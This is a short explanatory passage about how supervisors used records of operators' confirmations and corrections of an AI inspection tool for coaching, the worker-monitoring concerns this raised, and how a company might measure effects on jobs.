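At Ford, supervisors tracked how often operators confirmed or corrected an AI inspection tool, and used these records to target coaching. The records also let managers monitor individual workers, already a sensitive subject in the detergent factories. Removing names before managers see the records would reduce this worry, but managers would then need another way to offer coaching, such as letting operators ask for it.

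The diaries cannot show whether the workers' fears about their jobs came true. In a separate Accenture survey of 552 factory leaders, 46% agreed that employees' fear of losing their jobs was a serious concern, but that survey also measured opinion. To measure the effect, a company could introduce the tool on some lines before others and track the hours, pay and job of every worker, including those who leave, for a year or more.
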